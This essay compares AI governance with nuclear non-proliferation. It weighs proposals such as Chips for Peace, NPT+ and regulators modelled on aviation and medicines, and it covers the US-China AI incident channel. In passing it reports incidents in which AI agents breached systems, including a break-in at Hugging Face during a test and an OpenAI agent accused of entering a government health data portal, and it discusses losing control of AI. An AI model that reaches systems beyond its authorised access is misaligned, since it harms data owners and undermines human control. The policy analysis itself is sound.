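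Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson, that weak rules can grow stronger. But the present non-proliferation system took three decades to develop, and it took the shocks of India's nuclear test and Iraq's secret weapons programme. AI rivals are only months apart, so governments probably don't have that long to strengthen rules for AI.

### Where civilian use ends

Klyman and Piliero think non-proliferation was much easier because nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for their reactors and agree not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

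Horowitz and Kahn agree, and add that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. (It takes years to train a physicist, however, and nobody can copy one onto a thousand servers.)

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich doubts that the nuclear line was ever so sharp. In her essay for RWTH Aachen, she writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled the question through political, legal and technical bargaining. The technology supports her view, since the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb fuel. By the time uranium is enriched to 5 per cent, about two thirds of the work of reaching bomb grade is done. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium from its power stations, enough for 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure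 of 8 kg per bomb.

The lack of a natural line does not rule out an agreement about AI. But nuclear negotiators could define theirs in percentages and kilograms, which inspectors can measure. Nobody has found an equally stable unit for AI.

Developers have started to make their own distinctions between users. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full abilities. Governments could negotiate over who belongs in such a group, though this kind of restriction only works for closed models.

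A rule that separates civilian from military use would also miss the danger of losing control of a civilian AI system. As Robichaud says, people who worry about loss of control worry about civilian systems just as much as military ones.

### Shared fear and mutual vulnerability

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nuclear regime to a unique global consensus, which formed because people had seen what the bomb did. In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a comparable risk from AI. Röhrlich thinks this account of the nuclear regime is too simple. Several of its founders believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and more than ten years passed between Hiroshima and the creation of the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another decade, during which the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers.

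VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. These incidents are much better evidence than anyone had in 2023 that AI agents can get out of control, but they did far less damage than it would take to frighten every government at once.

Boudreaux and colleagues set a more demanding condition in the RAND report *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), as summarised by Hatz. They argue that the Baruch Plan favoured the country that was ahead, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would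 mean and what they would gain from restraint.

By that standard, AI in 2026 is closer to where nuclear weapons were in 1946 than in 1968. The United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither country has much reason to accept the present balance.

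The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep arming but required them to keep the bomb from others. The United States and China are both vulnerable to a terrorist with a capable AI model, or to an AI agent that nobody controls, whichever country is ahead. They could therefore agree on what to keep from third parties while still competing with each other. But Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and China's government would have to stop them from doing so.

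### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear bargain for the United States and its allies, who together account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

An international body would publish safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The standards would cover only models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Experts from the body would inspect members, and members would assess one another. Countries that profited most from AI would have to help the rest, for example with subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity or cash. The recipients would lead in deciding what kind of help they wanted.

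A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. But O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that a country could join, collect its chips and model weights, and then leave with them.

Suppliers have less leverage over a country that already has chips than over one that already has a reactor. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which the supplier can withhold, but chips work for years without further deliveries. Suppose a country is expelled with 50,000 H100s, about a third of what it would need today for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If training became three times as efficient each year, then a year later those chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time.

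Members could avoid this by offering access to models on their own servers, because they could cut off that access at once. But a country would then depend on foreigners for something its hospitals and ministries used every day, so the benefits that are easiest to withdraw from a defector are also the least attractive to a country deciding whether to join.

O'Keefe admits that the plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments that want AI for their own security might regulate them more leniently. He also leaves open whether China could join.

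### NPT+

The plan that Emery‑Xu and colleagues call NPT+ is closer to the nuclear treaty. A few major powers would keep frontier AI, agree on norms for using it, prevent its spread to anyone else, and compensate the countries that went without it. Those countries could use the models over the internet without holding them, and might also need security guarantees.

The main attraction of non-proliferation is that it requires little of the strongest countries. They would not have to let inspectors into their data centres, because enforcement would rely on tracking goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect less cheating than under a treaty that limits the leaders, since the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

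Against a defector, NPT+ relies on what the nuclear powers have used: export controls, the loss of benefits, and threats.

| | Chips for Peace | NPT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build frontier AI | Developers in member states, under common safety rules | A few major powers |
| What other countries get | Help of their choice, such as access to models, computing capacity or cash | Access to models over the internet, economic help, perhaps security guarantees |
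| What happens to a defector | Expulsion, and no more frontier chips or software | Export controls, loss of benefits, threats from the major powers |

Non-proliferation depends on the major powers continuing to care about it. They tend to overlook violations by friendly countries, and their companies want to sell to the countries left out. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated strict export controls through a committee called CoCom. Once the Soviet threat had gone, they replaced CoCom with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

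NPT+ would also leave the major powers free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that would be safe enough only if extra capability eventually stopped being worth the risk, as happened with nuclear arsenals. Otherwise, fewer countries would take dangerous risks, but one of them could still cause a disaster.

### What an abstaining country could expect

The United States has already tried sorting the world into countries that may have AI and countries that may not. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, the Biden administration's chip rule put close allies in one group with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia in another that could not buy the chips at all, and most countries in between. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, saying, according to NIPP, an American defence think tank, that it "would have stifled American innovation".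 The country with most of the chips gave up the restrictions, which is the kind of erosion Emery-Xu and colleagues had warned about a year earlier.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a clearer exchange than the earlier *Toward a Global Regime*, which treated chips mainly as something to monitor. Under the 2025 paper's Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

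Some countries seem willing to join a club to get access. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion essay, reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But China is competing for members. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would share technology.

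Countries can also download Kimi K3 for free, without promising anything in return. A club would have to offer something clearly better than the free models, but the better its offer, the more harm a defector could do with it. The nuclear powers faced the same problem. From the 1950s, the American Atoms for Peace programme supplied other countries with civilian nuclear facilities, which Robichaud says sped up the spread of the ability to make bomb fuel.

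### Aviation, medicines and incidents at sea

Critics of the nuclear model would rather start from bodies that manage technologies everybody has. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Afina and Lewis also favour the drug agency, because it releases products in stages and demands evidence at each stage. They also like the telecommunication union, whose members regularly revise its rules on radio, and an advisory body that would assess research for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

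These regulatory models fit most AI well. They would be much less useful against a secret government project, which has no customers and needs no approval. Aviation rules work partly because an airline from a country that ignores them may lose the right to land elsewhere, so even this model depends on having a benefit to withhold. A drug-style regulator would also have to supervise testing, as drug agencies do with human trials, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

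Klyman and Piliero would limit what countries do with AI rather than what AI they have. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other and to give warning of some of them. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to give notice of incidents or large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Giving governments the same responsibility for AI might encourage them to supervise developers.

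Emery-Xu and colleagues are less impressed by the space treaty, because weapons in orbit had little military value when the superpowers gave them up. Rules about behaviour are also hard to enforce without knowing who broke them. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

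Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests matching the model to the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Very dangerous but easy to get | Genetic engineering |
| Hardly dangerous | The internet |

This is more useful than choosing one analogy for everything, but a system can move between the rows. Frontier AI belongs in the first row as long as training it requires a huge data centre. Cheaper training and open release could put the same abilities in the second row within a few years, and a nuclear-style agreement might then be out of date soon after countries signed it.

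### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to little more than talks. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which match closely except that China's calls the talks an AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, so the name does not mean the two countries have agreed to discuss AI that far exceeds humans. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

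InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announced channel had no starting date, and that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other country. He thinks an AI agent getting into computers without permission is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the trigger to be something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

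By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

This is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than the 1968 treaty. The hotline gave two frightened governments a way to explain an accident, though it limited no weapons. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

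Exchanging test methods could go further than a hotline, if both sides are willing. The United States once told the Soviet Union about the idea of locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code, since each country was safer if the other's weapons had them. But Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing AI tests could raise the same problem. A general method for finding dangerous abilities reveals little, while a list of the tests that a country's best model has failed would show a rival what the model can do and where it is weak.
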